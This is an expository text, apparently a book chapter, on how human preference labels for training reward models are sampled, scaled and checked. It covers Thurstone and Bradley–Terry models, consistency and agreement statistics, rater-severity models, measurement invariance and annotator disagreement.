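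These objections seem right and apply to much commercial annotation, but they don't remove the sampling problem. Pharmacists who do annotation work may differ from other pharmacists. An expert can say which dose is safe, but has no special authority on whether the chatbot should suggest medicine to someone who asked only for encouragement. A developer who deliberately includes extra people from a small group needs to know the group's share of the population to calculate an average for the whole population.

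The right sample therefore depends on the question, even for a single reply to the nervous speaker.

| Question | Target population | How to find annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Is the dose safe? | Pharmacists and doctors | Check qualifications, and ask several |
| Does the reply follow company policy? | The people who wrote the policy | Train annotators and test them against the writers |
| Does the reply calm people down? | Users who are nervous about speaking | Invite a random sample of them, and follow up those who don't answer |
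| Should a chatbot suggest medicine unasked? | The public in the countries where it operates | Draw a random sample and weight it |

A single "which reply is better?" label mixes answers to all four questions. Even the word "users" needs a definition, because the people who use a chatbot most are a different group from everyone who has tried it. Neither group includes people its advice affects only indirectly, such as the speaker's audience.

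Developers have to name the target population before they collect any answers, because sampling error can only be defined relative to a population. Every term in Meng's formula refers to one: *f* is the share of it that was sampled, and *σ* and *ρ* describe the people in it. A developer who chooses the target afterwards can always say it was "people who annotate for our supplier". Then *f* is 1 and the sampling error is zero, but the dataset describes only the people who happened to be available.

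## From paired comparisons to a reward score

Developers have to turn annotators' choices into scores. Reward models do this with a method that psychologists developed to study how people compare weights and sounds, and soon applied to opinions.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

Psychologists in the nineteenth century had people lift two weights and say which was heavier. When the weights were close, the same person gave different answers on different occasions. Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, used this inconsistency to measure distance. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) reasons roughly as follows:

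1. Each time someone looks at a sample of handwriting, it strikes them as slightly better or worse than usual. These impressions form a bell curve around a typical value.
2. When they compare two samples, they choose the one that seems better at that moment.
3. If the typical values are close, the curves overlap and the choice often changes. If they are far apart, it hardly ever does.
4. A researcher can therefore work back from the share of choices to the distance between the samples.

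In symbols,

*S*₁ − *S*₂ = *x*₁₂ × √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*rσ*₁*σ*₂)

Here *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the typical values, *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the spreads of the two curves, and *r* is the correlation between the two impressions. The share of people choosing the first sample determines *x*₁₂, which is 0 for an even split and about 0.67 for 75%. Thurstone described five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. The simplest, Case V, assumes equal spreads and no correlation, so the distance is √2 × *x*₁₂ in units of the common spread.

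Thurstone called the resulting scale "at best an artificial construct", which is more cautious than much of the writing about reward scores. He also said that a researcher must first specify the quality people are comparing, and a plain "better" label doesn't specify one.

### From weights to nationalities

Thurstone recalled in *The Measurement of Value* that he found lifted weights dull to teach, so he began asking students which of two crimes was more serious, or which of two nationalities they would rather associate with.

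For *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), 239 undergraduates compared 21 nationalities and races in all 210 possible pairs. They were told to underline one of each pair, even if they had to guess. Thurstone calculated a scale value for each group, then used these values to estimate the percentage of students who chose one group over the other in each pair. The estimates differed from the observed percentages by 3 percentage points on average. Part of this difference was random error, because when 21 of the pairs appeared a second time, the observed percentages changed by about 2 points.

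The largest average discrepancy, 6 points, was for Jews. About 15% of the students were Jewish and prejudice was common among the rest, so Thurstone suspected that opinion was split into two groups instead of forming a bell curve. He had warned a year earlier that the method was unsafe for a group divided in this way. Overall, the study is good evidence that one scale could summarise these students' choices, but not that the scale measured anything about the nationalities.

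### The Bradley–Terry model

In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version of the paired-comparison model that reward models use. Bradley worked on taste tests, in which people can say which of two samples they prefer but have no natural unit for how good each one is. Bradley (1982) notes in *Paired Comparisons* that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same model for chess players in 1929.

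The model gives each item a positive number, its worth. If A has worth *w*ᴀ and B has worth *w*ʙ, then

P(A beats B) = *w*ᴀ / (*w*ᴀ + *w*ʙ)

An item with a worth of 3 beats an item with a worth of 1 three times out of four. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the odds that A wins are *w*ᴀ/*w*ʙ. Taking logarithms turns this ratio into a difference:

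log odds = ln *w*ᴀ − ln *w*ʙ = *r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ

A reward model produces the score *r*, which is the logarithm of an item's worth. For two replies, the first reply's reward minus the second's is therefore the logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers the first.

To train a reward model, a developer adjusts it to minimise the total of the following loss over all the recorded choices:

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₊ − *r*₋))]

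The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice, *r*₊ is the score of the preferred reply, and *r*₋ is the score of the other. If the preferred reply scores 1.1 higher, the model gives that choice a probability of 75% and the loss is 0.29. If it scores 1.1 lower, the loss is 1.39.

Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's Case V differ only in the shape of the curve they assume for random variation, and Bradley reports that they give very similar results in practice.

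### A test with three replies

Suppose annotators compare three replies to the nervous speaker. A is warm, B is brisk and C is a list of breathing exercises. A beats B 75% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1 in both cases, so the odds that A beats C should be 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. Thurstone's Case V predicts 91%.

Now suppose that A beats C only 65% of the time. With a dozen votes on each pair, this could plausibly be chance, but with a hundred it would be strong evidence that the three replies don't lie on one scale. Perhaps annotators compare A and B on warmth, and B and C on practicality, but find A and C so different that they struggle to choose.

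Majorities still rank the replies A, B, C, so nothing is wrong with the order. Only the distances fail to add up.

### Scores on different prompts

The model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them. Thurstone could also choose where to put zero on his scale, and he assigned it to "American".

The problem goes further in RLHF, because annotators normally compare replies to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives two replies to the nervous speaker scores of 2.0 and 0.9, and two replies about mixing cleaning products scores of 7.0 and 5.9. A developer could subtract 5 from both cleaning scores without changing any prediction about annotators' choices. Those choices are therefore no evidence that the best cleaning reply is better than the best reply to the speaker. The reward model will still rank the two replies, since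 one network produces all the scores, even though no annotator compared them.

Ouyang and colleagues shifted InstructGPT's reward scores so that replies written by annotators averaged zero. This set a single zero point for the whole reward model, not one for each prompt. Lacking these separate zero points usually does little harm in reinforcement learning, because adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a prompt doesn't change which reply scores highest. It matters if a developer discards all training examples below a fixed score, or concludes from average rewards that a model is better at chemistry than at comforting people.

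*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proposes having annotators compare replies to different prompts. This would connect the reward scales for those prompts, but annotators would need a standard for judging whether a reply that comforts one person is better than a reply that warns another about bleach.

### Circular choices, fit and dimensions

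Statisticians developed several ways to find out whether a set of comparisons justifies a single scale. In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting *circular triads*, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If a person compares every pair among *n* items and item *i* wins *s*ᵢ times, the number of circular triads is

*n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − Σ *s*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ − 1)/2

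Suppose an annotator compares every pair of five replies, which win 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 times. The reply with four wins beats both others in 6 triads, and the reply with three wins does so in 3, so 9 of the 10 triads are consistent and one is circular. Five items can produce at most 5 circular triads, so Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, where 1 means no circular triads. An annotator who flipped a coin for every pair would average 0.5.

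A cycle count would not reveal the problem with A, B and C, because it does not include the size of each majority. Bradley's test of fit compares the observed votes with the votes the fitted model predicts. In one taste test, people made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. The second version beat the first 112 times out of 140, and the model predicted about 116. The total misfit was 2.02. If the model were correct, a misfit at least that large would occur about 36% of the time, so Bradley saw no reason to doubt the model.

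Bradley found that the model usually fitted the results of food and consumer tests. When it failed, one product often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which suggests that people were judging on more than one dimension. Researchers can also look for extra dimensions with factor analysis, which Thurstone helped to develop. It estimates how many underlying qualities would explain the correlations among a set of ratings. For example, if people rated replies for warmth, accuracy and clarity, researchers could check whether a single factor explained most of the pattern.

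An annotator who always prefers the longer reply would pass all these checks, and a model can fit pooled votes well even when they come from groups with opposite tastes.

### Which checks reward-model papers run

Lambert and colleagues report that developers most often evaluate a reward model by holding back some of the comparisons and measuring how often the model agrees with them. In the papers they cite, reward models agreed with people roughly 60–75% of the time.

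One reason for the lack of other checks is that most datasets can't support them. According to Sun and colleagues, each reply in a reward-modelling dataset typically appears in only one comparison, but finding a circular triad requires comparing each of three replies with the other two. A test of fit is possible for Chatbot Arena, where an early analysis had more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. Reward models can work with far fewer comparisons per reply because they predict scores from the text.

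OpenAI's annotators ranked more than two replies to a prompt. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so their recorded preferences are consistent even if they would have chosen inconsistently between pairs.

In a 2022 Anthropic paper, Bai and colleagues partially tested the formula's fit by checking whether annotators preferred the higher-scoring reply about as often as the score difference implied. The match was good for a reward model trained only on helpfulness and slightly worse for one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness. This supports the formula on average, but errors in opposite directions on different prompts could cancel out.

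Recent papers that count cycles mostly examine AI judges. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) collected 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers for *LFQA-HP-1M*, but they report transitivity violations only for three language models, at rates from 4.7% to 15.3%. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) looked for inconsistent choices in two preference datasets, also with language models as the judges. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) used Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient on three models that ranked homeless households and emergency patients by priority. The model with the fewest cycles was not the one whose rankings changed least when the exercise was repeated, so the number of cycles is a poor guide to how stable a model's rankings are.

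*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of language models' taste in films, comes closest to the older practice. It compares the number of cycles with the numbers expected from coin flips and from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, and tests whether the fitted scores predict the choices in pairs left out of the fitting.

It is unclear how common cycles are among human annotators. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training methods, attributes them to different qualities dominating different comparisons. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tests reward models that can represent cycles, but it uses artificial cycles, made by judging each pair of replies on a different quality. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a language model's apparent cycles can come from switching between several consistent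 rankings. Annotators might do the same, and a group can produce a cycle even when every member is consistent.

Collecting suitable data would be affordable for a large developer. Five replies to each prompt make ten pairs, so collecting 30 votes on each pair for 50 prompts would take 15,000 judgements. Lambert estimates that each judgement costs a dollar or more, so the total would be at least $15,000.

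### What training recovers when the model is wrong

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that when one scale does not fit people's choices, a developer with enough data and a flexible enough network gets the scores of the Bradley–Terry model closest to people's actual choice probabilities. Closeness is averaged over the pairs in the dataset, so pairs that appear more often count for more.

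For the three replies to the nervous speaker, with equal numbers of votes on each pair, the closest model gives these predictions:

| Pair | Actual share for the first reply | Closest Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 75% | 64% |
| B against C | 75% | 64% |
| A against C | 65% | 76% |

More votes in the same proportions would not improve these predictions. If the developer collected extra votes only on A against C, the scores would move to fit that pair better, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

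Pukdee and colleagues demonstrated the effect with artificial data. They created one set of choices that followed the Bradley–Terry model and another that violated it but had the same best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second. The learned scores approached the same values in both cases, so a developer who looked only at the scores could not have told which set violated the model.

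Pukdee and colleagues also prove that the model fits if, for a given prompt, the winning and losing replies come from independent sources. They accept that this condition may be hard to test on real text. It is doubtful when someone makes the preferred reply by editing the rejected one.

### Can anyone measure a sensation?

Even a perfect fit does not establish that the scores are measurements. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physicists and psychologists to decide whether sensations could be measured. The committee was still divided when it issued its final report in 1940.

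The physicist Norman Campbell, the leading sceptic, argued that length is measurable because people can lay rods end to end and find that the lengths add up. Nobody can combine two equal sensations of loudness in this way to get a sensation twice as loud.

The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose loudness scale the committee had discussed, replied in 1946 by defining measurement more broadly, as assigning numbers to things according to a rule. He said that different rules produce different kinds of scale. An *ordinal* scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an *interval* scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences are meaningful but zero is arbitrary. A *ratio* scale, such as length, also has a true zero.

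The psychologist Joel Michell objected in 1997 that Stevens's definition lets psychologists skip the main question, which is whether an attribute comes in amounts. That has to be discovered, and a rule for assigning numbers doesn't establish it. Michell seems right. By Stevens's definition, even a reward model that fits badly measures something, because it assigns numbers by a rule.

The Bradley–Terry model is a partial answer to Campbell. Under the model, the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C equals the distance from A to C, and annotators' choices can prove this wrong, as in the example. If the distances add up across many replies, that is some evidence for an interval scale.

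However, the unit of that scale comes from people's inconsistency. If all annotators always preferred A to B and B to C, the model could only estimate the distances as infinite. Michell raised a similar puzzle about the Rasch model, a close relative used in educational testing: removing the random error would leave only an order.

Thurstone described a related difficulty in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927). If people's impressions of some items vary more than their impressions of others, 71% of judgements can favour the better item in each of two pairs, even when the quality gap in one pair is one and a half times the gap in the other. Bradley–Terry assumes equal variability. If annotators are less sure about poems than about recipes, a reward difference of 1.1 between two poems may therefore represent a larger difference in quality than the same reward difference between two recipes.

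### Is predictive accuracy enough?

Engineers can object that none of this matters if a reward model predicts which reply people will prefer. Sun and colleagues make this case carefully, arguing that a reward model only has to rank replies correctly to pick the best one, so any scores that preserve the order will do. They show that an ordinary classifier can replace the Bradley–Terry model, and support this alternative with more than 12,000 experimental runs.

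This argument is convincing when a developer generates several replies and keeps the one with the highest score. It depends on the replies having a consistent order. A cycle (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A) would contradict that, but a few cycles among similar replies would do little harm.

The defence is weaker for reinforcement learning, which maximises an average score minus a penalty for changing the model. If replies A, B and C score 2.2, 1.1 and 0, a language model that always gives B has the same average score as one that gives A half the time and C the other half. Raising A's score to 5 leaves the order unchanged but makes the second model's average more than twice the first's. The sizes of the scores can therefore affect what a model learns, especially when it cannot produce the best reply every time.

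Accuracy is also a poor test of those sizes. The closest Bradley–Terry model gives the higher score to the more popular reply in all three pairs of the example, so it matches about 72% of individual votes. That is the highest accuracy any model could reach on these pairs, even though this model's probabilities are all wrong by about 11 points.

Thurstone also wanted his theory to predict, but he set it the harder task of reconstructing percentages erased from a table of comparisons. He knew that a regression equation could fill the gaps too, but thought it "leaves us no wiser as to the underlying phenomena". A developer could apply his test to the three replies by hiding the votes on A against C and predicting them from the other two pairs. The prediction would be 90%, but the actual figure would be 65%.

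## Telling rater error from real disagreement

If 65 of 100 annotators prefer one reply and 35 prefer the other, a Bradley–Terry model treats the split as random variation around a single scale. But some of the 35 may have made mistakes, some may have different tastes, and others may have understood the question differently, and the votes alone don't show which. A developer would want to discard the mistakes and perhaps respect the differences in taste, but can only fix a misunderstanding by rewriting the question.

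### Agreement and kappa

Dataset builders usually begin by measuring how often annotators agree. The percentage can be high simply because almost every item gets the same label. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic, *kappa*, that allows for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

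Suppose two annotators check 100 replies, and each calls 10 of them harmful.

| | Second annotator: harmful | Second annotator: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: harmful | 5 | 5 |
| First annotator: harmless | 5 | 85 |

Suppose two raters each flag 10 of 100 replies as harmful, and their labels agree on 90 replies. If each had picked 10 at random, they would on average both have flagged 1 and both have passed 81, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each had flagged half the replies and they had still agreed on 90%, kappa would be 0.80.

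The low kappa in this example points to a real problem, even though critics complain that kappa is unfairly low when annotators work on rare categories. Between them, the two annotators flagged 15 replies, but they agreed on only 5. That should worry a developer building a filter for harmful replies. It matters less to a developer who only wants to know what share of replies is harmful, since both annotators put it at 10%.

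For graded scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In the quadratic version, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calculated weighted kappa for two public preference datasets, using individual judgements that the builders had previously released only in combined form. The value was 0.27 for MultiPref, in which four annotators compared each pair of replies, and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, in which three to five annotators scored each reply. Not counting pairs where everyone saw at most a slight difference, annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's.

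Kappa measures only whether labels match. If two annotators always choose the longer reply, their kappa is 1, even if the instructions told them to judge accuracy.

### Item, annotator and situation

To find out where disagreement comes from, Chew and colleagues divide the error in a label into three parts:

*ε*ᵢⱼₜ = *β*ⱼ + *ρ*ᵢ + *σ*ᵢⱼₜ

The term *β*ⱼ is the difficulty of item *j*. For example, anyone might misread the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk". The term *ρ*ᵢ is a lasting tendency of annotator *i*, such as getting medical claims wrong for lack of medical knowledge. The last term, *σ*ᵢⱼₜ, is specific to the occasion, as when a tired annotator rejects a claim about Venus that she accepted the day before.

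This version assumes that each item has one true label, *μ*ⱼ. For tasks such as judging offensiveness, Chew and colleagues let each annotator have a personal true label:

*μ*ᵢⱼ = *μ*ⱼ + *δ*ᵢⱼ

Here *δ*ᵢⱼ is the annotator's stable departure from the shared interpretation. An annotator who always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive is not making an error, even if most people disagree. But an annotator who considers sarcasm offensive and repeatedly misses it is still making errors.

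Chew and colleagues tested the model on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had labeled whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Two months later the same people reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were.

The results depended on the definition of an error. When an error meant departing from the consensus, the odds of error varied more between items (standard deviation 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale) than between annotators (0.30). Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error, but part of that result is built in, because the researchers identified ambiguity from the annotations themselves. When an error meant rejecting one's own earlier label, the pattern reversed, with standard deviations of 0.05 for items and 1.19 for annotators. Chew and colleagues conclude that personal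 truths describe this task better than a single shared truth.

The evidence seems more mixed than that. In a further analysis, they estimated what determined whether a reviewer accepted a label.

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| The reviewer | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The particular pairing of labeller and reviewer | 0.23 |
| The labeller | 0.02 |

People therefore differed greatly in how strictly they reviewed labels. A strict reviewer will reject more of everyone's labels, including her own, which could explain the reversal even if all four people agreed on the correct labels. The pairing effect is better evidence of different interpretations, because it means some people consistently accept each other's reasoning. But it is much smaller than the item effect, and the sixteen pairings include the four in which people reviewed their own labels. Chew and colleagues also warn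 that two annotators may agree because they share a shortcut or learned from the same examples. With only four annotators, any estimate of how much annotators vary is rough.

The method needs several annotators per item, and ideally repeated judgements. It also cannot detect an error that everyone makes, because that error becomes part of the consensus.

### Adjusting for strict and lenient raters

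Exam boards have long had to deal with examiners who differ in strictness. They use *item response theory*, a family of models that jointly estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of the questions. Rater models also estimate how strict each examiner is.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied a rater model to scores from OpenAI's early work on training summarisers with human feedback. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, which included language models, human writers and the first three sentences of the article.

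Two raters gave the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time, but their weighted kappa was only 0.50. Most raters gave many 7s, so chance agreement was high, as in the example of the harmful replies.

The model estimates the odds that a rater gives a score of *k* and not the score just below it:

ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *ρ* − *τ*ₖ

*θ* is the quality of the summary, *δ* is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, *ρ* is the rater's severity, and *τ*ₖ is the rater's own threshold for step *k*. Because each rater has their own thresholds, we can also use the model to identify raters who avoid the ends of the scale.

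Suppose *θ* − *δ* − *τ*₆ is 1. A lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 favours a 6 over a 5 by odds of about 4.5 to 1 (*e*^1.5), while a strict rater with a severity of 0.5 favours it by only 1.6 to 1 (*e*^0.5). If the two have scored enough summaries in common, the model can estimate both their severities and the quality of the summaries, even though their scores differ.

The adjustment changed the ranking. In the raw averages, T5 was the best language model, a model trained on human-written news summaries was second, and the larger of two models trained on human feedback was third. After the adjustment, both human-feedback models ranked above T5 and the human-written summaries. One unusually severe rater, who kept to the middle of the scale, had scored the new winner.

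There are reasons to doubt the new ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they saw, so a severe rater should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also had to fit the model to each source separately, because the data could not support a combined version. Scores from separate fits are comparable only if their scales are linked. Otherwise, a harsh group of raters can look average. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the work as a proof of concept, and it gives stronger evidence that raters differ than that the human-feedback models were best.

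*PEBS* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward modelling by estimating a separate calibration for each annotator. It argues that a pooled reward model fits an average rater who matches no actual annotator, much as Quetelet's average man matched few soldiers.

A rater model cannot detect a habit that all the raters share. If all fifteen liked long summaries, *θ* would partly measure length. The model also removes a rater's severity whether or not it was justified, and a strict rater may be the only one who noticed the mistakes.

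### When groups understand the question differently

An instrument has *measurement invariance* if people with the same standing on a construct answer alike whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

P(*Y* = *y* | *η*, *G* = *g*) = P(*Y* = *y* | *η*)

for every answer *y*, every standing *η* on the construct and every group *g*. Once we know *η*, learning someone's group should tell us nothing more about how they will answer. Groups may still differ in their average answers if they differ on the construct itself. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), which applies the idea to chatbots that take personality questionnaires, calls invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations.

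Suppose two groups of annotators compare the warm and brisk replies to the nervous speaker. They value the same things, but understand "helpful" differently.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would rather receive the warm reply | 80% | 80% |
| Find the brisk reply more informative | 90% | 90% |
| Find the warm reply more supportive | 90% | 90% |
| Understand "helpful" to mean | informative | supportive |
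| Choose the warm reply as "more helpful" | 10% | 90% |

A developer who sees only the last row will think that the groups have opposite values. If the groups are the same size, the combined vote splits evenly, although 80% of people want the warm reply. Personalising the chatbot would make matters worse, because group 1 would get the brisk reply that only a fifth of them want.

Repeating the question would not reveal the problem, because both groups would answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest cognitive interviews or statistical comparisons between groups.

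The most common comparison uses factor analysis. For each question, the researcher models the answer as

answer = *ν* + *λη* + random error

where *λ* is how strongly the answer responds to the construct and *ν* is the expected answer from someone for whom *η* is zero. The researcher then tests whether groups share these values. If only *λ* is the same (*metric invariance*), the groups' scales resemble Celsius and kelvin, which have degrees of the same size but different zeros. It is then safe to compare differences between people within each group, but not the groups' averages. Comparing averages requires *ν* to match as well (*scalar invariance*). *Strict invariance* also requires the same amount of random error.

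*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed public support for military AI in nine countries. When the researchers treated support as a single quality, metric invariance held but scalar invariance failed, so a ranking of the countries by overall support could partly reflect how people in each country use the scale. When they separated lethal from non-lethal uses, scalar invariance just passed the conventional threshold.

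### Tests for unfair questions

Another approach came out of disputes about fairness in American testing. Geisinger writes in *The History of Bias Assessment in Educational and Psychological Testing* that research on the subject did not really begin until the early 1960s, and that the courts took an interest in admissions and employment tests soon after the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

In one of the best-known disputes, the Golden Rule insurance company sued Illinois and the Educational Testing Service (ETS), arguing that the state's licensing exam for insurance agents, which ETS wrote, discriminated against Black candidates. In a 1984 settlement, ETS agreed to prefer questions on which Black and white candidates' success rates differed least. It also agreed to publish results by race for each question, which it had never done before, according to Education Week (1984).

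This rule is unreliable because a gap in success rates can come from the question or from differences in what the candidates have learned. Psychometricians therefore look for *differential item functioning* by comparing people from different groups who have the same score on the whole test. In the invented example below, 80% of group A and 20% of group B are high scorers.

| | High scorers correct | Low scorers correct | Whole group correct |
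|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, group A | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Question 1, group B | 90% | 50% | 58% |
| Question 2, group A | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| Question 2, group B | 88% | 58% | 64% |

The Golden Rule procedure would keep question 2 and avoid question 1, even though question 1 treats candidates with the same score alike and question 2 favours group B by 18 points at both levels. *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction* (1987) reports that the procedure, when tried on questions from the Scholastic Aptitude Test, was ineffective at detecting biased questions and might make tests less reliable and valid.

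Differential item functioning can miss a bias shared by every question, because the total score used for comparison comes from the same test. If every question favours one group equally, the total does too, and no single question stands out. The method could have missed a cultural bias running through all the Army tests. When it does flag a question, someone still has to study that question to decide whether the difference is unfair.

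Preference datasets often record only a single "which is better?" label, so researchers have no other score on which to match annotators. To match them, researchers would need to ask several questions about the same quality, such as whether a reply is useful, whether it answers the question and whether the annotator would want to receive it.

### Comparing values across countries

A positive result can also mislead, as social scientists who compare values across countries have argued for more than a decade. The dispute centres on Christian Welzel's index of emancipative values, which combines World Values Survey answers about subjects such as gender equality and personal freedom. The index often fails invariance tests, and critics take this as a sign that people in different countries understand the questions differently.

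Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) reply in *Non-invariance?* that much of the failure is a mathematical result of survey scales having a highest and a lowest value. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation can be as high as 0.5 when answers average 0.5, but only about 0.22 when they average 0.95. In a country where nearly everyone supports gender equality, the answers have little room to vary together, so a test may indicate non-invariance even though people understand the questions in the same way.

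Welzel and colleagues also argue that the index is *formative*, meaning that its questions define the concept, as a basket of goods defines the cost of living. Bread and fuel prices need not rise together to belong in the same basket. The usual invariance tests assume a *reflective* measure, in which one underlying attitude causes all the answers. They would give more weight to whether countries' scores relate to other things, such as democracy, in the way theory predicts.

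In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues answer that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason for treating the index as formative. They add that checking scores against outside facts already assumes the scores are comparable. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, calls the formative approach authoritarian because the researcher declares that a concept exists in every country without testing whether it does. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* accepts that narrow use of invariance tests can mislead, but uses simulations and survey data to argue that a biased measure can still show the expected correlations. *Against the Mainstream*, a rejoinder from Welzel and colleagues, offers a mathematical proof that differences in group averages on closed scales produce non-invariance.

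Welzel and colleagues seem right that a failed test does not prove that people understood the questions differently. But they may still have understood them differently, and good correlations can't rule that out. A failed test is a reason to interview people in the countries concerned. Calling an index formative wouldn't solve the problem in the example of the two groups either. A developer may define helpfulness as information plus support, but annotators who see only the word "helpful" will still apply their own definitions.

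### Tests on annotators

Researchers have come closest to testing a preference dataset for invariance in work on hate speech. The corpus behind *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) suits these methods because its annotators answered ten questions about each comment, on qualities such as insult, dehumanisation and violence. The rater model distinguished strict from lenient annotators with a reliability of 94%.

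Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, used the corpus to test whether an annotator's severity depended on whom a comment targeted. They compared how severely 4,276 annotators rated comments about Black people and comments about white people. For the typical Black annotator, the odds of a higher hate rating were 1.42 times as great when the target was Black. For the typical white annotator, the figure was 0.97, so the target made almost no difference.

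Individuals varied widely within both groups, and most showed no statistically significant leaning. This fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that demographic details barely help to predict a new person's ratings. But agreement statistics would not have revealed the group difference, because agreement was about the same among Black annotators, among white annotators and in the whole pool.

The model cannot show whether Black annotators had a lower threshold or recognised insults that others missed. Sachdeva and colleagues avoid the word "bias" because nobody has a correct rating to compare with. A later analysis of the same corpus, *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), found that broadly similar language predicted high ratings from white annotators and annotators of colour, but the groups differed in some respects, such as how they rated material that depended on context.

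*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) used factor analysis to compare hate-speech annotators by age and personality, and found that strict invariance failed. This does not by itself show that the groups really disagreed. Strict invariance requires equal random error across groups, so it can fail simply because one group answers less carefully.

No published preference dataset appears to have been through such a test. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) comes close, with about 23,000 human judgements on how to act in everyday situations. The average tendency to choose an action that showed a given trait was similar across demographic groups. But similar averages don't show that the questions are fair, since question 2 in the exam example had equal averages and was the unfair one. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing for differential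 item functioning, but in their own experiments they test for inconsistency instead. PRISM would be a natural place to start, because it links people's ratings to their backgrounds.

### Should disagreement be preserved?

Many researchers now argue that developers should stop treating disagreement as noise, a position called *perspectivism*. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, which may weight annotators differently but still produces one label, from a strong form, which keeps the full range of answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025; *Selbstzweck* is German for "end in itself") argues for perspectivism in preference data on the grounds that a single consensus label erases differences in people's values.

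The main evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who read samples of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and recorded one or more likely causes for each.

| Some of the likely causes | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between annotators reflect individual tastes, not mistakes. They also found that standard reward models, which don't account for this, favoured one reply about as decisively when annotators were divided as when they agreed.

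However, the table doesn't establish how many disagreements were mistakes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites the work as showing that annotation error accounts for fewer than a quarter of cases. But the error category covers flaws in the replies, such as false statements, which annotators may have missed or weighed differently. The researchers also inferred the causes from the replies without asking the annotators. Two replies almost always differ in length, so a reader could have attributed a disagreement to length even if both annotators had chosen at random.

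A better test would compare how much people disagree with each other to how much they disagree with themselves. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), an annotator who re-rated some images after six months had a weighted kappa of 0.54 with her own earlier ratings. Rating images is a different task, but the figure suggests that some of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 would remain even if everyone had the same tastes.

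*Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), a study of how people label the logical links between sentences, warns that variation can come from misinterpretation as well as from valid differences in perspective. *Beyond Consensus* separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. But this distinction doesn't identify which disagreements should influence a model, since a shared misunderstanding of "helpful" is systematic too.

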